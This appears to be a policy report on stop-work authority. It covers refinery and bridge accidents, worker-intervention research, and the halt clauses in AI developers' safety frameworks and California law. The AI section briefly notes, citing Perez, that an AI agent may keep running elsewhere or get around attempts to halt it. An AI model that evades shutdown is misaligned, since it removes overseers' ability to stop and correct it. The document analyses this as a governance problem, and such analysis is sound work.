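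The operator's supervisor and the shift team leader considered the leak serious but not bad enough for a shutdown, and called the refinery's fire department. Some 40 people came to the unit. Two inspectors told the group that corrosion was thinning the pipe but that it should last until 2016. They were relying on measurements of other sections, but the steel in the leaking section contained very little silicon and had corroded much faster. Chevron's metallurgists had recommended in 2009 that refineries inspect every section of such pipes, but the Richmond refinery had not done so for this pipe.

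The group wanted to see the leak before choosing between a clamp and a shutdown. Firefighters first tried to pull off the insulation with a hooked pole, which may have punctured the pipe. Two of them then climbed a scaffold and cut away the metal covering. White vapour appeared, and the oil-soaked insulation caught fire a few feet from them. Their colleagues put out the fire and knocked off more insulation with hoses. Managers did not decide to shut down until oil began to spray from the pipe, and a shutdown takes hours. The pipe ruptured, and a cloud of vapour engulfed 19 employees before igniting at 18:33. All 19 survived, but about 15,000 people from the surrounding area sought medical treatment in the following weeks.

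Workers at Richmond had successfully used stop-work authority when somebody skipped a step in a procedure or wore the wrong protective equipment. On 6 August some people recommended shutting down the unit, but nobody formally invoked the authority. One told the CSB, "once I gave my opinion, I walked away", leaving the head operator to decide. Another suggested stopping to reconsider the job, but a manager replied that it was an emergency and had to be done immediately. The worker gave up, not wanting to "take any flack for stopping the job myself".

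Stopping the insulation work would have kept the firefighters off the scaffold but left the pipe leaking. Shutting down the unit would have dealt with the leak, but it would also have halted the first stage of refining. Chevron's policy let any individual "stop work" without distinguishing between stopping a task and shutting down a unit. A worker who would readily stop a colleague without a harness might well doubt that the same policy allowed them to shut down a crude unit while managers, inspectors and fire officers were still discussing what to do.

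Fear was part of the problem. Chevron had surveyed its staff in 2008 and 2010. In 2008, 95% of operators and mechanics thought they should stop anyone's unsafe work at any time, but only 68% said they did. The share who thought that stopping work could get people into trouble rose from 7% to 12% between the surveys. The CSB also emphasises a fall from 77% to 64% in the share of managers and engineers who would stop anyone's unsafe work. That evidence is weaker, because only 47 managers and engineers answered in 2008 and the fall is not statistically significant after allowing for chance in both surveys.

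Lack of information was also a factor, as it had been at Texas City. Some firefighters believed the oil was at about 130°F, and the CSB's interviews suggest that some would have objected to the job if they had known the real temperature.

The CSB repeated the view it took after the Tosco fire, that planning prevents accidents better than stop-work authority, and added that a worker in an emergency may have to oppose a whole group. It preferred that companies set criteria in advance, so that staff only have to decide whether a leak meets them. Chevron has since adopted a leak protocol that requires staff to clear the area of non-essential people, gather specialists at a safe distance and work through a checklist that includes the temperature and the pipe's corrosion history. The protocol also lists situations that require a shutdown, and the CSB believes it would require one for a similar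 leak.

This is better than waiting for a brave individual, but how well it works depends on the criteria. The specialists at Richmond were wrong about the pipe's thickness, and a checklist might not have corrected them. The operator knew within minutes that nobody could isolate the leak, so a rule based on that fact would have been much harder to misapply.

### California's three powers

Governor Jerry Brown responded to the fire by setting up a working group of state agencies (Wilson 2017, *California's Revised Safety Regulations for Oil Refineries*, a briefing paper for the office of Washington State's governor). California's new refinery rule, section 5189.1 of title 8 of the state's regulations, took effect in October 2017. It requires every refinery to have stop-work procedures that guarantee three powers (California Department of Industrial Relations, *Process Safety Management for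 Petroleum Refineries*).

| Power | Who holds it | Grounds | Effect | Must the refinery record it? |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| Refuse a task | Every employee, including contractors' staff | The task could reasonably result in death or serious physical harm | That worker does not do it | No |
| Recommend a partial or complete shutdown | Every employee, including contractors' staff | A process safety hazard | The operator in charge of the unit decides | Yes |
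| Shut down a process, partly or completely | The qualified operator in charge of the unit | A process safety hazard | The process stops | Yes |

None of these lets an ordinary worker stop someone else's task, as anyone on an offshore platform may do. According to its *Status Change Summary*, the U.S. Chemical Safety Board had asked California to go further and let workers and their representatives stop work they perceived as unsafe until the employer resolved the matter or the regulator intervened. Refineries may still grant that power themselves, as Chevron's policy did before the rule existed.

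Like the Steelworkers' model agreement, the rule lets most workers only recommend a shutdown. That caution is reasonable, but some workers at Richmond recommended a shutdown and it made no difference. The rule improves on this by giving the operator who hears the recommendation the legal power to act on it. The refinery must also document every recommendation and shutdown, and give the regulator these records on request. The regulator could then compare how often workers recommended a shutdown with how often one followed, which the offshore rule does not make possible.

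However, the operator does not have to explain why a recommendation was rejected. A worker who submits a written hazard report is entitled to a written response within 30 days, but that is far too slow for a leaking pipe. Requiring a short written explanation afterward would add little work and might make operators and managers take recommendations more seriously at the time.

Other parts of the California rule rely less on individual workers' courage. Operating procedures must state the conditions that require an emergency shutdown. The employer must take at least one of the precautions in the rule before letting anyone near a leak of hazardous material. At least every five years, a team that includes an employee representative must assess the refinery's safety culture, including whether it prioritizes process safety during upsets.

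The Western States Petroleum Association, which represents refiners, filed two lawsuits in 2019 against parts of this rule and a related environmental regulation. It settled both with the state under a *Settlement Agreement* (2025). The state then proposed amendments, which the California Department of Industrial Relations' *Notice of Public Hearing* describes as a response to the lawsuit that would clarify the rule and simplify compliance. The department held a hearing on 15 January 2026, but its rulemaking page gives no date for the amendments to take effect. The department publishes the 2017 text as the regulation.

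The California Department of Industrial Relations' *Process Safety Management for Petroleum Refineries* (2025) proposes narrowing the definition of who can represent workers. The current definition may include the local or international union. The new one would require a representative to be an employee who is on site and qualified for the task. This could exclude a specialist from the union's headquarters, who may know more about accidents at other refineries and has less to fear from the local manager.

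The Occupational Safety and Health Standards Board, which writes California's workplace safety rules, reports in its *Initial Statement of Reasons* (2025) that refineries have complied with the rule and that their safety has improved significantly, though serious upsets continue. The rule changed many other things at once, so this does not show how much the stop-work powers contributed. A state bill, SB 966, would put the same three powers into statute and require employers to have procedures for them by 1 April 2027, according to an analysis for the California Legislature. An agency could not then remove the powers by amending its own regulation.

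### Toledo, 2022: an upset with 3,712 alarms

Procedures at BP's refinery near Toledo, Ohio, gave workers similar powers. One gave all employees and contractors' staff the right and responsibility to stop unsafe work, and some operating procedures gave qualified operators full authority to shut down their units. Some of the staff had used stop-work authority before, but on 20 September 2022 nobody used it in time to prevent a fire that killed two brothers, Ben and Max Morrissey. The U.S. Chemical Safety Board's *Fatal Naphtha Release and Fire at BP-Husky Toledo Refinery* (2024) traces the accident to a minor upset the evening before.

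Water had overflowed into a stream of naphtha and disturbed the equipment downstream. By morning a relief valve was opening and closing so violently that it shook the pipes. An operator warned over the radio that the pipe could not take much more and said, "Somebody needs to make a call out here ASAP." About 25 minutes later a small drain line broke off and naphtha escaped. Staff shut down the affected unit but kept running the crude unit, which now had only one place to send its naphtha.

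Pressure in the crude unit's tower opened relief valves at least 11 times during the day shift. That afternoon, managers and process engineers decided they did not need to shut the unit down or put it into circulation, a holding mode in which oil keeps moving through the equipment without normal production. They identified some ways to stabilise the tower but apparently did not pass them on to the night shift.

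In the evening, a night-shift board operator tried to lower the level in another vessel by opening a valve. Soon after 18:00 the naphtha overflowed into a drum that normally held fuel gas. Control room staff did not realise where the liquid was coming from and told the crew outside to drain the drum as fast as possible. Several of the staff believed the drum contained a mixture of water and amine, a chemical used to clean gas. The Morrisseys opened extra valves and removed a flange, releasing naphtha onto the ground. It caught fire at 18:46.

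Nineteen minutes earlier, the refinery coordinator had ordered the entire refinery to shut down because liquid was reaching the furnaces. He later called this "a very easy decision". But naphtha kept flowing towards the drum until a board operator closed the valve at 19:04. The order did not stop the brothers either, because nobody else knew they were draining the drum onto the ground. Shutting down a plant does not necessarily stop a dangerous task within it, so the people giving the order also have to find out what everyone outside is doing.

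Between 06:50 and 18:49, the control system recorded 3,712 alarms, or about one every 12 seconds. The CSB found that this flood of alarms delayed responses to the important ones, caused mistakes and disrupted communication between shifts. With fewer alarms, the night shift might have noticed the overflow and stopped it. The number of alarms should have been reason enough to stop, but the operators were busy dealing with each problem as it came up. One of them thought it was a "normal upset" and that "we can get this".

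The CSB listed the failure to shut down or go into circulation, by stop-work authority or otherwise, as a contributing cause. It recommended that the refinery's new operator, Ohio Refining Company, give employees clear authority to stop work, with detailed procedures and regular training, particularly for alarm floods. Training may help, but BP had already put the authority in writing, and an operator overwhelmed by alarms will find it hard to judge when to use it.

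Two of the CSB's other recommendations are more promising. It asked the company to specify when an abnormal situation has become too difficult to manage and what staff should do then, such as shutting down or going into circulation. Circulation gives a hesitant operator a less drastic option than a full shutdown. The company has since written a procedure for the crude tower with specific limits. The CSB calculated that these limits would have required staff to shut the tower down or start circulation before noon, more than six hours before the fire.

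The CSB also asked for automatic safeguards against overfilling. In 2016, BP's designers apparently removed a planned interlock that would have closed the naphtha valve when the level downstream got too high. Naphtha overflowed by the same route in 2019, but operators closed the valve before the naphtha reached the furnaces. BP did not add an automatic safeguard afterwards, so in 2022 the refinery again depended on someone noticing in time.

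### The Florida bridge, 2018: five parties at one meeting

Responsibility for the footbridge at Florida International University (FIU) was spread more widely than at Toledo, where one company ran the whole site. FIGG Bridge Engineers designed the bridge, and the contractor MCM was building it for the university. Bolton, Perez and Associates served as consulting engineers, and the Florida Department of Transportation supervised the project. On 15 March 2018 the 174-foot span fell onto an eight-lane road in Miami, killing one bridge worker and five people in vehicles. The National Transportation Safety Board (NTSB), which investigates transport accidents in the United States, describes the collapse in *Pedestrian Bridge Collapse Over SW 8th Street* (2019).

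FIGG had miscalculated the loads on the bridge and its strength. Another firm, Louis Berger, reviewed the design but missed the errors. Cracks appeared before the contractor lifted the span into place, and grew after crews loosened steel rods inside it. FIGG proposed tightening the rods again to return the structure to its earlier state. According to the engineering magazine ENR, nobody independently reviewed this plan, which the NTSB called a "rushed change order".

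FIGG presented the plan on the morning of 15 March. The Miami Herald, citing the NTSB's findings, reports that all five parties already knew about the cracks and attended the meeting. The crew went ahead that day with traffic still passing underneath. Equipment World's *NTSB* reports that the agency's staff noted that the transport department, the university, MCM and Bolton, Perez all had the authority to close the road and did not use it. Investigators' documents show that no project leader discussed suspending work and that the leaders kept to their contractual roles, according to the Miami Herald.

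Each party could easily have left the decision to somebody else. FIGG knew the structure best and did not think it was about to fall, so the others would have had to overrule the designer on an engineering question. The transport department was an obvious choice to close the road, but its officials had heard the same reassurance. In the Piper Alpha disaster, nobody had authority over all the neighbouring platforms. Several parties in Miami had enough authority to act, but no particular one was required to.

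The NTSB found that all five failed to stop work and close the road, and that this made the consequences of the collapse worse. WLRN's *Street Should Have Closed before FIU Bridge Collapse, Feds Say* (2019) reports that OSHA put more of the blame on the engineers, who it said should have had the street closed. The two findings are compatible, because FIGG was best placed to recognise the danger but the others did not need to prove FIGG wrong before acting.

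Closing the road and halting the work were also separate decisions. Closing the road would have protected drivers but not the crew tightening the rods. If the crew had stopped but the road had stayed open, drivers would still have been passing under a cracked bridge. A closure was easier to defend because it required only some doubt about the bridge and would have caused just a traffic jam if FIGG had been right.

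The drivers had not attended the meeting and had no way to refuse to work under the bridge, so they depended on somebody at the site to protect them. A right to stop work that covers only dangers to workers would leave out the drivers, the people most exposed in this case.

The NTSB told Florida's transport department to close roads when such cracks appear, according to WLRN's *After FIU Bridge Collapse, Feds Say FDOT Needs To Close Roads* (2019). This makes one body responsible for closing the road and bases the decision on something an inspector can see, much as Chevron's protocol does for leaks. The department still needs to decide in advance how bad a crack must be to require a closure, or the next inspector to find one will have to ask the designer whether it matters.

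## Why workers do not stop work: what the research found

Accident investigations mostly cover days when nobody stopped the work in time, so they can't show how often workers halt dangerous jobs on ordinary days. Researchers have tried to find out through surveys, focus groups, laboratory experiments and, in one case, three months of following people at work. Most of the studies are small, and none measures whether stop-work authority reduces accidents, but they explain a good deal about why people keep working.

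### How often people step in

The largest survey, published in *Study* (Ragain, Ragain and colleagues, 2011), covered more than 2,600 employees in 14 countries, two-thirds of them in oil and gas services. Respondents reported seeing an average of three unsafe acts a week and intervening in 39% of them. About four in five interventions changed the colleague's behaviour immediately, but only about half had a lasting effect. Overall, employees immediately stopped about a third of the unsafe acts they saw.

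Respondents intervened more often (in 62% of cases) when they also recorded the unsafe act on an observation card. Filling in cards may encourage people to speak up, or people may prefer to write up cases they have already dealt with.

In EHS Today's *Frontline Workers and Safety Managers in the Oil and Gas Industry*, 93.5% of frontline workers said they speak up when they see a colleague depart from a safe practice. Ragain and colleagues' figure of 39% is more believable because they compared how many unsafe acts people saw with how many they acted on, while the EHS Today survey recorded what people said they generally do. Even 39% probably overstates how often workers halt a whole job.

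### Crews that stop without calling it a stop

*We can stop work, but then nothing gets done* (Weber, MacGregor and colleagues, 2018) reports on ten focus groups with workers in various roles in the liquefied petroleum gas industry. The researchers concluded that stopping an unsafe task depends on social, technical and procedural circumstances as well as a worker's willingness. But focus groups reveal only what people remember and are prepared to say in front of colleagues. David Provan, who worked on the study, later pointed out on the podcast The Safety of Work (*How are stop work decisions made?*) that the team never saw anyone decide to stop.

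Jop Havinga observed decisions to stop work during three months at a water utility, where he rode with six crews, ten operators in all, repairing burst mains and leaking pipes. In *Deciding to stop work or deciding how work is done?*, Havinga, Bancroft and Rae (2021) counted a stop whenever a crew did not finish a job at the assigned time with its usual members, or considered not doing so. By this definition, stops were routine. More than half of the days Havinga observed included at least one, and operators who worked alone handed over all or part of almost half their jobs.

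The crews saw these decisions as finding the best way to do the job, not as safety decisions. They handed a job over because another crew had better tools or more people, because their shift would end too soon, or because customers would be inconvenienced if the water was cut off at dinner time. They told the dispatchers what the next crew would need and did not have to justify themselves. New operators learned when to hand over a job as part of learning the trade. One operator called "zero harm" a motto, but said that "stopping when you don't feel safe is actually how we do things".

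Many of these stops had little to do with danger, so their frequency doesn't measure how often workers use stop-work authority. But some made the work safer, for example because a better-equipped crew took over, and nobody had to confront a supervisor. The utility also had advantages that a drilling rig or refinery lacks, since many leaks could wait and another crew could usually take over. If a job was urgent and no other crew was free, the first crew carried on. Havinga accepted on the podcast that workers also face difficult decisions to stop, but thought that organising work differently could avoid many of them.

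### Missing the danger, or doubting it

Surveys about intervening leave out hazards that nobody noticed, and those mattered most in the last hours at Texas City. Ragain and colleagues' survey offers some indirect evidence about such hazards, because respondents also explained why they had acted unsafely themselves. They said it was usually because they did not know the act was unsafe or because somebody was rushing them. Only 8% blamed an unwillingness to make the extra effort, but 82% said that was the usual reason other people acted unsafely.

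Experience can make a hazard look smaller than it is. IRMI's *Stop Work Authority and the Bystander Effect* suggests that workers play down a risk because they have done similar work in the same way before. Offshore, that experience can easily mislead them because deaths on any one rig are rare. Joseph Leimkuhler, a drilling executive, told a 2018 workshop that about 1.5 people a year die for every 50 rigs working in the Gulf of Mexico, a rate that had barely changed since the early 1980s (National Academies, *Current Systems for Worker Responses to Unsafe Conditions, Worker Interventions, and Reporting*, 2018). That is about one death per rig every 33 years, so a worker could spend a whole career on one rig without seeing a colleague die. Tom Knode, a safety director, told the same workshop that one type of event could happen at ten companies without anyone connecting the cases.

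People who notice a danger may still doubt that it is serious enough to mention. Mark Noort, then at the London School of Economics, studied this in an experiment where a research assistant is about to walk across a raised plank that looks too weak. The participant can prevent the apparent accident only by speaking up. CIRAS's *Are you listening really listening* reports that about half of people in Noort's research withheld their concerns even when the consequences could be fatal.

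The participants had no job to lose, so fear of dismissal cannot explain their silence. They may have doubted their own judgement, felt awkward about contradicting the researchers, or assumed that somebody had already checked the plank. A welder watching an experienced supervisor might also assume that somebody had checked for hazards, with much more at stake.

People can also be partly silent, expressing only some of their concern, which *The sounds of safety silence* (Noort, Reader and Gillespie, 2021) calls "muted" safety voice. For example, a co-pilot may hint at a problem instead of telling the captain about it. In a company's records this would look like silence, although an attentive supervisor could have picked up the hint.

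### Fear, rank and insecure jobs

A quarter of the respondents in Ragain and colleagues' survey said that when they didn't intervene, it was because they expected the other person to become angry or defensive. They had some reason to expect this, since they reported that colleagues reacted defensively in 27% of interventions and angrily in 16%. Managers can promise not to punish workers who intervene, but that doesn't protect those workers from a colleague's anger.

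Dismissal is a greater worry for people who cannot easily find another job. In *A qualitative investigation of Hispanic construction worker perspectives*, many American construction workers felt that their only way to oppose unsafe conditions was to leave. *Highly Educated Immigrant Workers’ Perspectives of Occupational Health and Safety* found that several participants in Canada knew of their right to refuse unsafe work, but participants seldom used it because they feared losing hours or their jobs. In a broader group, *Young workers’ perceptions about occupational carcinogens* found that only about 62% of respondents felt comfortable refusing an unsafe task of their own.

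Oil and gas workers describe similar fears. DeSmog's *Oil and Gas Worker Survey Sheds Light on Unstable and Unsafe Working* (2023) quotes Leo Lindner, who discussed safety with other workers in connection with a survey by the group True Transition, as saying that anyone seen as a troublemaker "will be run off". Only about 4% of American oil and gas extraction workers belonged to a union in 2022, so few could ask a steward to speak for them.

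Contractors' staff are probably the most exposed, because an operator can have them taken off a site. In the National Academies' *Barriers to Effective Worker Empowerment* (2018), Donald Holmstrom, a former CSB director, called it "a significant gap" that some regulations do not apply to contractors, who employ most of the people on drilling rigs. But none of these studies compares contractors' and operators' staff doing the same job, so the size of the effect is unknown.

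Rank can keep people quiet even when nobody threatens them. Peres, Smith and Sasangohar (2020), in *Worker-centered investigation of issues with procedural systems*, interviewed 20 men with experience in drilling, refineries, chemical plants and similar work on the US Gulf Coast. They recruited the men through a staffing agency because employers who let researchers in tend to be those already trying to improve. Pressure from immediate supervisors led to many departures from written procedures. One chemical plant worker said his employer kept its procedures in a locked cabinet, and workers had to ask the supervisor to fetch them. Workers who wanted to check whether a job should stop therefore had to first ask the supervisor, who was the person most likely to want the job finished.

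Supervisors may not know how to respond to a worker's doubts either. Chris Beckett, a former chief executive of Pacific Drilling, told the workshop that the industry promotes people for technical skill without training them to lead. He also said that bad news gets filtered out before it reaches the chief executive. These are one executive's opinions, but they are consistent with what the Gulf Coast workers said about their supervisors.

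### Stops that cost time and change nothing

Almost a fifth of Ragain and colleagues' respondents said they kept quiet because speaking up would not change the other person's behaviour. Havinga's crews felt similarly about cancelling jobs, which their employer's checklists required if they could not meet every item. All but one of the crews said that at least one item on that day's lists was impossible. Whether they ticked the item, left it blank or put a cross beside it, they did the job in much the same way. If they had cancelled, the next crew would have faced the same item with the same tools.

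Havinga saw only one stop that resulted from a checklist rule. An operator found that his job was inside a rail corridor and called for a railway observer. He already knew the rule and never opened the checklist. Unlike in other cases, stopping would improve conditions for the next crew, because the dispatchers could arrange an observer.

Time pressure makes a pointless stop even less attractive. One operator said that thoroughly inspecting a crew's truck, trailer and excavator could take two hours, and crews expected comments from supervisors if they lost that much working time. They also felt more pressure to finish when customers had no water. At the most remote depot, where people often heard what happened to cancelled jobs, operators were especially aware that a stop made work for their colleagues. According to Safety+Health, employees elsewhere have also told safety consultants that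 if their department slowed down, another would have to speed up.

Formal stop-work schemes can add paperwork and suspicion to the lost time. Greenshields (2017), in *Why Formal Stop Work Schemes Do Not Work*, interviewed six people from safety-critical industries in Western Canada. They said formal stops were counterproductive because they created bureaucracy and could lead to a reprimand. They found that casual warnings worked, such as telling a colleague he was standing in the wrong place. Six interviews cannot establish that formal schemes generally fail, and a casual warning is not enough to shut down a refinery's crude unit.

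Managers' response to one stop can also discourage the next. H2Tools (2025) summarises a case from a CCPS book in which operators had clear written authority to start an emergency shutdown without anyone's approval. In interviews, they confirmed that they had been trained in the procedure and understood it. But management did not support the authority, and its investigations undermined the shutdown process. An explosion then injured people and damaged the plant. A clearly written policy will not reassure operators who expect a shutdown to lead to an investigation of their own conduct.

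### What a stop costs the firm and the worker

Some of this reluctance makes sense for the worker, even when stopping would be better for the firm. In the simplest case, a firm should stop work when *p* × *L* is greater than *C*, where *p* is the chance that continuing will cause a disaster that stopping would prevent, *L* is the loss from that disaster, and *C* is the cost of stopping. This means the firm should stop when *p* is greater than *C* / *L*, the break-even chance.

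In this example, *C* is the roughly $22,000 an hour that BP paid for the Deepwater Horizon, and *L* is the $274 million cost of the 1987 blowout.

| Length of stop | Cost of the rig | Stop if the chance of a blowout is above |
|---|---|---|
| One hour | $22,000 | About 1 in 12,000 |
| One day | $533,000 | About 1 in 510 |
| One week | $3.7 million | About 1 in 73 |

These thresholds are rough. A stop also delays other contractors, whose time costs money, and this raises the threshold. The Macondo blowout cost BP far more than $274 million, which lowers it. The firm only needs to judge whether the chance of a blowout is above the threshold, not calculate it exactly, which nobody can do from one strange reading. An unexplained pressure reading during a test of the well's seal is surely reason enough to stop for an hour.

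Suppose the chance of a blowout is 1 in 1,000. An hour's stop then costs $22,000 and avoids an expected loss of $274,000, so the firm should stop. A thousand such stops would cost $22 million and prevent one blowout on average. The other 999 would prevent nothing, and nobody could tell which stop had mattered, because the blowout would not have happened. A manager who reviewed the stops one at a time would see almost nothing but lost hours.

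The worker who calls the stop receives none of the $274 million. The worker's direct benefit is a smaller chance of being killed. If a blowout killed the same share of the crew as on the Deepwater Horizon (11 of 126), carrying on would give each person about a 1 in 11,500 chance of dying. Suppose, for illustration, that a worker who calls a stop has a 1 in 20 chance of losing the job, and with it a year's pay. Calling the stop would then cost the worker about two and a half weeks' pay on average, and many people would accept a 1 in 11,500 chance of death to avoid that.

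Workers also care about their colleagues, and many would consider the same two and a half weeks' pay a small price for removing a 1 in 1,000 chance of a disaster that kills eleven people. But they would have to believe the chance was that high. Someone who has seen odd readings before might estimate it at 1 in 100,000, and then even a generous person could reasonably keep working.

The company can change both sides of this calculation. With set limits on pressure or temperature, workers can tell when the danger is greater than it looks. Protection from reprisal reduces what they stand to lose by speaking up. If the chance of losing the job fell from 1 in 20 to 1 in 1,000, the expected cost would drop to about two hours' pay. A written promise alone won't achieve this, because workers will judge the chance by what happened to the last person who stopped a job. For a contractor's employee,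 the operator's record matters as much as the employer's.

### Training people to speak up, or planning the work differently

Airlines have the longest experience of teaching junior staff to challenge their superiors. Early versions of their crew training, called crew resource management, strongly emphasised assertiveness. Havinga and colleagues report that some courses made people more willing to challenge a superior during training exercises, but that studies have not found that crew resource management as a whole improves safety, in aviation or elsewhere. Airline accidents are so rare that a useful course might have no measurable effect on the accident rate. Still, the willingness shown in exercises may not carry over to real flights, because trainees have been told to speak up and risk nothing by doing so.

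In their plank experiment with 404 participants, Noort and colleagues tested three cheaper measures: making the hazard more obvious, making people's responsibilities clear and encouraging them to speak. The measures helped only at particular stages of the hazard and only if people were already concerned. Even then, they affected only speech that draws on knowledge, such as giving information about the danger or asking about it. A well-timed question can make a supervisor look again, but a stop-work programme needs somebody to say "stop".

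Ragain and colleagues' findings suggest that training should cover how to intervene as well as whether to. People who assume a colleague is lazy will probably cause resentment, and will miss the real reason if the colleague was being rushed or did not know about the hazard. Asking why the job is being done that way may work better than being firm, though the survey did not test this.

Havinga and colleagues would rather change how organisations plan work. They suggest involving operators in planning, teaching new staff when to hand a job over, and providing specialist crews or other methods for jobs the first crew cannot do safely. A worker could then propose a better way to do the job instead of opposing it. JPT's *Safe To Start* describes a related approach in which every department, not just the crew, looks for risks before the job begins. It reports fewer events in two case studies but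 gives no figures. There was also no comparison group, so other changes could explain the improvement.

Neither approach has been shown to prevent accidents. Havinga and colleagues doubt that workers need special training or policies to stop work, but they studied a utility where stopping was already easy and dispatchers took operators at their word. Workers who expect to be removed from a site for stopping work may need both. The focus-group study in the gas industry found that a written authority at least gave people something to cite when they wanted to stop.

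For work that a company can plan, redesign should come first. It gives workers an alternative to going ahead with the job, and it doesn't depend on the most junior person present being brave. In a refinery, putting a unit into circulation is a similar alternative. Redesign helps less when something unexpected happens and no alternative has been planned. Somebody then has to speak up, and training may make that a little more likely.

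Leimkuhler proposed a third remedy, protected reporting, modelled on a programme at US airlines. A committee with one member each from the airline, the regulator and the employees reviews reports of safety problems. If it accepts a report, neither the regulator nor the company can punish the person who made it. The protection does not cover lying, crime, drink or drugs, or intentional disregard for safety. At the time, the airlines had not had a fatal passenger crash since 2009. Leimkuhler credited the programme for this, though airlines had also improved many other things. BSEE was considering a similar scheme offshore but did not believe it had the legal power to grant the exemptions from punishment. Such reports could reveal hazards that workers at other companies have not yet recognised, but they would rarely come in time to stop a job, as with calls to BSEE's hotline.

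## Who may halt training or release under AI developers' rules and the law

Employees of the leading AI developers can report a danger, but their companies' published rules give them no right to stop the work that causes it. Senior executives make that decision. Most frontier AI developers, the companies that train the most capable general-purpose models, publish a safety framework that sets out which capabilities require which safeguards and when to hold back training or release. According to *Anthropic’s RSP v3.0*, an analysis by the AI governance research centre GovAI, these frameworks became a foundation for laws in California, New York and the European Union. Those laws also do more for people who report a danger than for people who try to stop it.

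### Training, internal use and release

Training adjusts a model's weights, the billions of numbers that determine how it behaves. Engineers can stop a training run by ending the job on the company's computers, and can usually resume it from the last saved copy. Internal use begins when staff start using the model inside the company, often as an agent that writes code or does other tasks by itself. To stop internal use, staff have to shut down every running copy and cancel its access to other systems. Release lets outsiders use the model. A company that runs the model on its own servers can withdraw it, but if it has published the weights, it cannot recall the copies people have downloaded.

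A training run is easier to stop safely than a chemical unit, because nothing keeps reacting once the computers stop. AI agents are harder to stop. The legal scholar Perez (2026) warns in *The Law of Stop* that stopping an agent at one point may leave its activity running elsewhere, and that the system itself may get around attempts to halt it. These problems can also arise during training, since developers now train models partly by letting them act as agents. OpenAI, the maker of ChatGPT, reports in *Control Room* that it has built a central system that halts a model's output within 35 seconds of someone deciding to intervene.

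### The halt clauses at Anthropic and OpenAI

The table compares version 3.4 of Anthropic's *Responsible Scaling Policy* (2026), in effect since 8 July 2026, with version 2 of OpenAI's *Preparedness Framework* (2025). Anthropic makes the Claude models.

| | Anthropic | OpenAI |
|---|---|---|
| What triggers a halt | A model that can automate AI research, if Anthropic has a clear lead or all its close rivals have strong safeguards | A "Critical" capability in biology and chemistry, cybersecurity or AI self-improvement |
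| Who decides | The chief executive and the Responsible Scaling Officer | The chief executive or a person they designate, with advice from a Safety Advisory Group |
| Who can overrule them | The board and a separate trust, in one situation | The board |
| What an ordinary employee can do | Report a breach, anonymously if they wish | Raise a concern |
| Who approves a restart | No separate rule, so the same two people | No separate rule, so the same executive |
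| Models already in use | Covered by risk reports every three to six months, with earlier updates for some | Reviewed again if safeguards appear to be failing |

The first version of Anthropic's policy had a simpler halt clause, which committed the company to pause development and deployment if it could not put adequate safeguards in place before a model reached the next level of capability, as GovAI explains. Anthropic dropped that pledge in version 3.0, on 24 February 2026.

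Anthropic's current policy requires a delay in two situations, both involving a "highly capable" model. A model qualifies if it could replace all of Anthropic's research scientists and engineers at a competitive cost, or if it has helped to double the pace of AI progress. If Anthropic has such a model, or soon will, and has clear evidence that no competitor is close, it must delay until it can make a strong case that it has contained the risk of catastrophe. If all its close competitors can already make that case, it must delay until its safeguards are at least as good as theirs. Otherwise, Anthropic says only that it would "strongly consider" pausing. A model that could help somebody make a biological weapon but could not automate research would not trigger either requirement, although Anthropic promises to keep its existing protections against that danger.

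Anthropic may also end the first kind of delay if it no longer believes it has a significant lead, even though the model would be as dangerous as before and a rival would have a similar one. On an offshore platform, by contrast, work may resume only when the danger has gone or turns out never to have existed.

OpenAI's clause is blunter and requires the company to "halt further development" when a model reaches a Critical level, until it has *specified* adequate safeguards and security controls. Another part of the framework requires safeguards that sufficiently reduce the risk during development, so a specification alone should not be enough. But the framework leaves both judgements to the same executive. At the lower "High" level, development may continue under security controls, but OpenAI must have safeguards in place before release.

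OpenAI has now used that clause. In September 2026 it designated a model called Astra as its first to reach the Critical level, for cybersecurity, according to OpenAI's *Path to Astra*. It had paused some training for two weeks that summer, according to Fortune's *OpenAI says it paused AI training for two weeks* (2026). In the 2025 framework, OpenAI expected to update the framework before any model reached the Critical level. It was still rewriting it in August, according to Constantin (2026), in *OpenAI is rewriting its safety rules after the Hugging Face breach*.

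### Google DeepMind, Meta and the rest

*Common Elements of Frontier AI Safety Policies* (2025), by the evaluation organisation METR, compares the policies of twelve developers. Nine had conditions for halting deployment and eight for halting development. Six had both: Anthropic, OpenAI, Google DeepMind, Meta, Microsoft and G42. Amazon, xAI and Naver covered only deployment, Magic and NVIDIA covered only development, and Cohere had neither. The comparison dates from December 2025 and uses the version of Anthropic's policy that still contained the pledge to pause.

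Google DeepMind, which makes the Gemini models, built version 3.0 of its framework around "critical capability levels", at which a model may pose a heightened risk of severe harm unless the company takes precautions. Before launching a model that has reached one of these levels, the company reviews a safety case much like those for British offshore platforms, although it reviews its own while offshore operators submit theirs to a regulator. Version 3.0 extended these reviews to some large internal deployments.

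Under Meta's policy, which had the plainest wording, the company would "stop development" if a model reached the critical threshold and Meta could not reduce the risk. But someone at Meta would have to conclude that the risk could not be reduced, and an optimistic engineering team could delay that conclusion for a long time.

### What an employee can do

Anthropic promises protection from retaliation to staff who report a breach of its policy. They can choose among several recipients, including at least one executive who does not answer to the Responsible Scaling Officer. A complaint about that officer can go to a board member. The company must investigate promptly and update the board every quarter. It also shares its full risk reports with at least 200 employees and a lightly redacted version with most of the others, which lets many of them check the executives' reasoning.

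Any OpenAI employee can raise a concern about a violation of the framework or how the company carries it out. Employees can ask for a summary of a model's test results and of the advisory group's recommendation, except where the information is highly sensitive.

Both channels are mainly for reporting breaches of the company's own rules. A researcher who thinks a training run is dangerous but cannot point to a broken rule is in a similar position to an Ontario safety representative who finds a hazard that no regulation covers. Investigating whether the company has followed its policy also takes time, and an agent can do a lot of damage in the meantime.

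OpenAI's separate *Frontier Governance Framework* comes a little closer to stop-work authority. It lists "employee escalation" among the ways OpenAI may learn of a safety incident, and provides for response teams that contain incidents when necessary. An employee can therefore start a process that may end in a halt, much as a Californian refinery worker can recommend a shutdown.

### Legal protection for reporting, refusing and stopping

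California's SB 53, in force since January 2026, protects employees who assess or manage the risk of critical safety incidents. They may tell the state's attorney general, a federal authority or a suitable manager about a breach of the Act, or about a specific and substantial danger to public health or safety arising from a catastrophic risk. Large developers must also give them an anonymous way to report internally, but the Act does not mention stopping work.

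An older section of California's labour code forbids employers from punishing an employee for refusing to take part in something that would break the law. SB 53 requires large developers to comply with the frameworks they publish under it, according to the text that METR quotes. An engineer who refused to help release a model in breach of such a framework would therefore have a reasonable, though novel, argument for protection.

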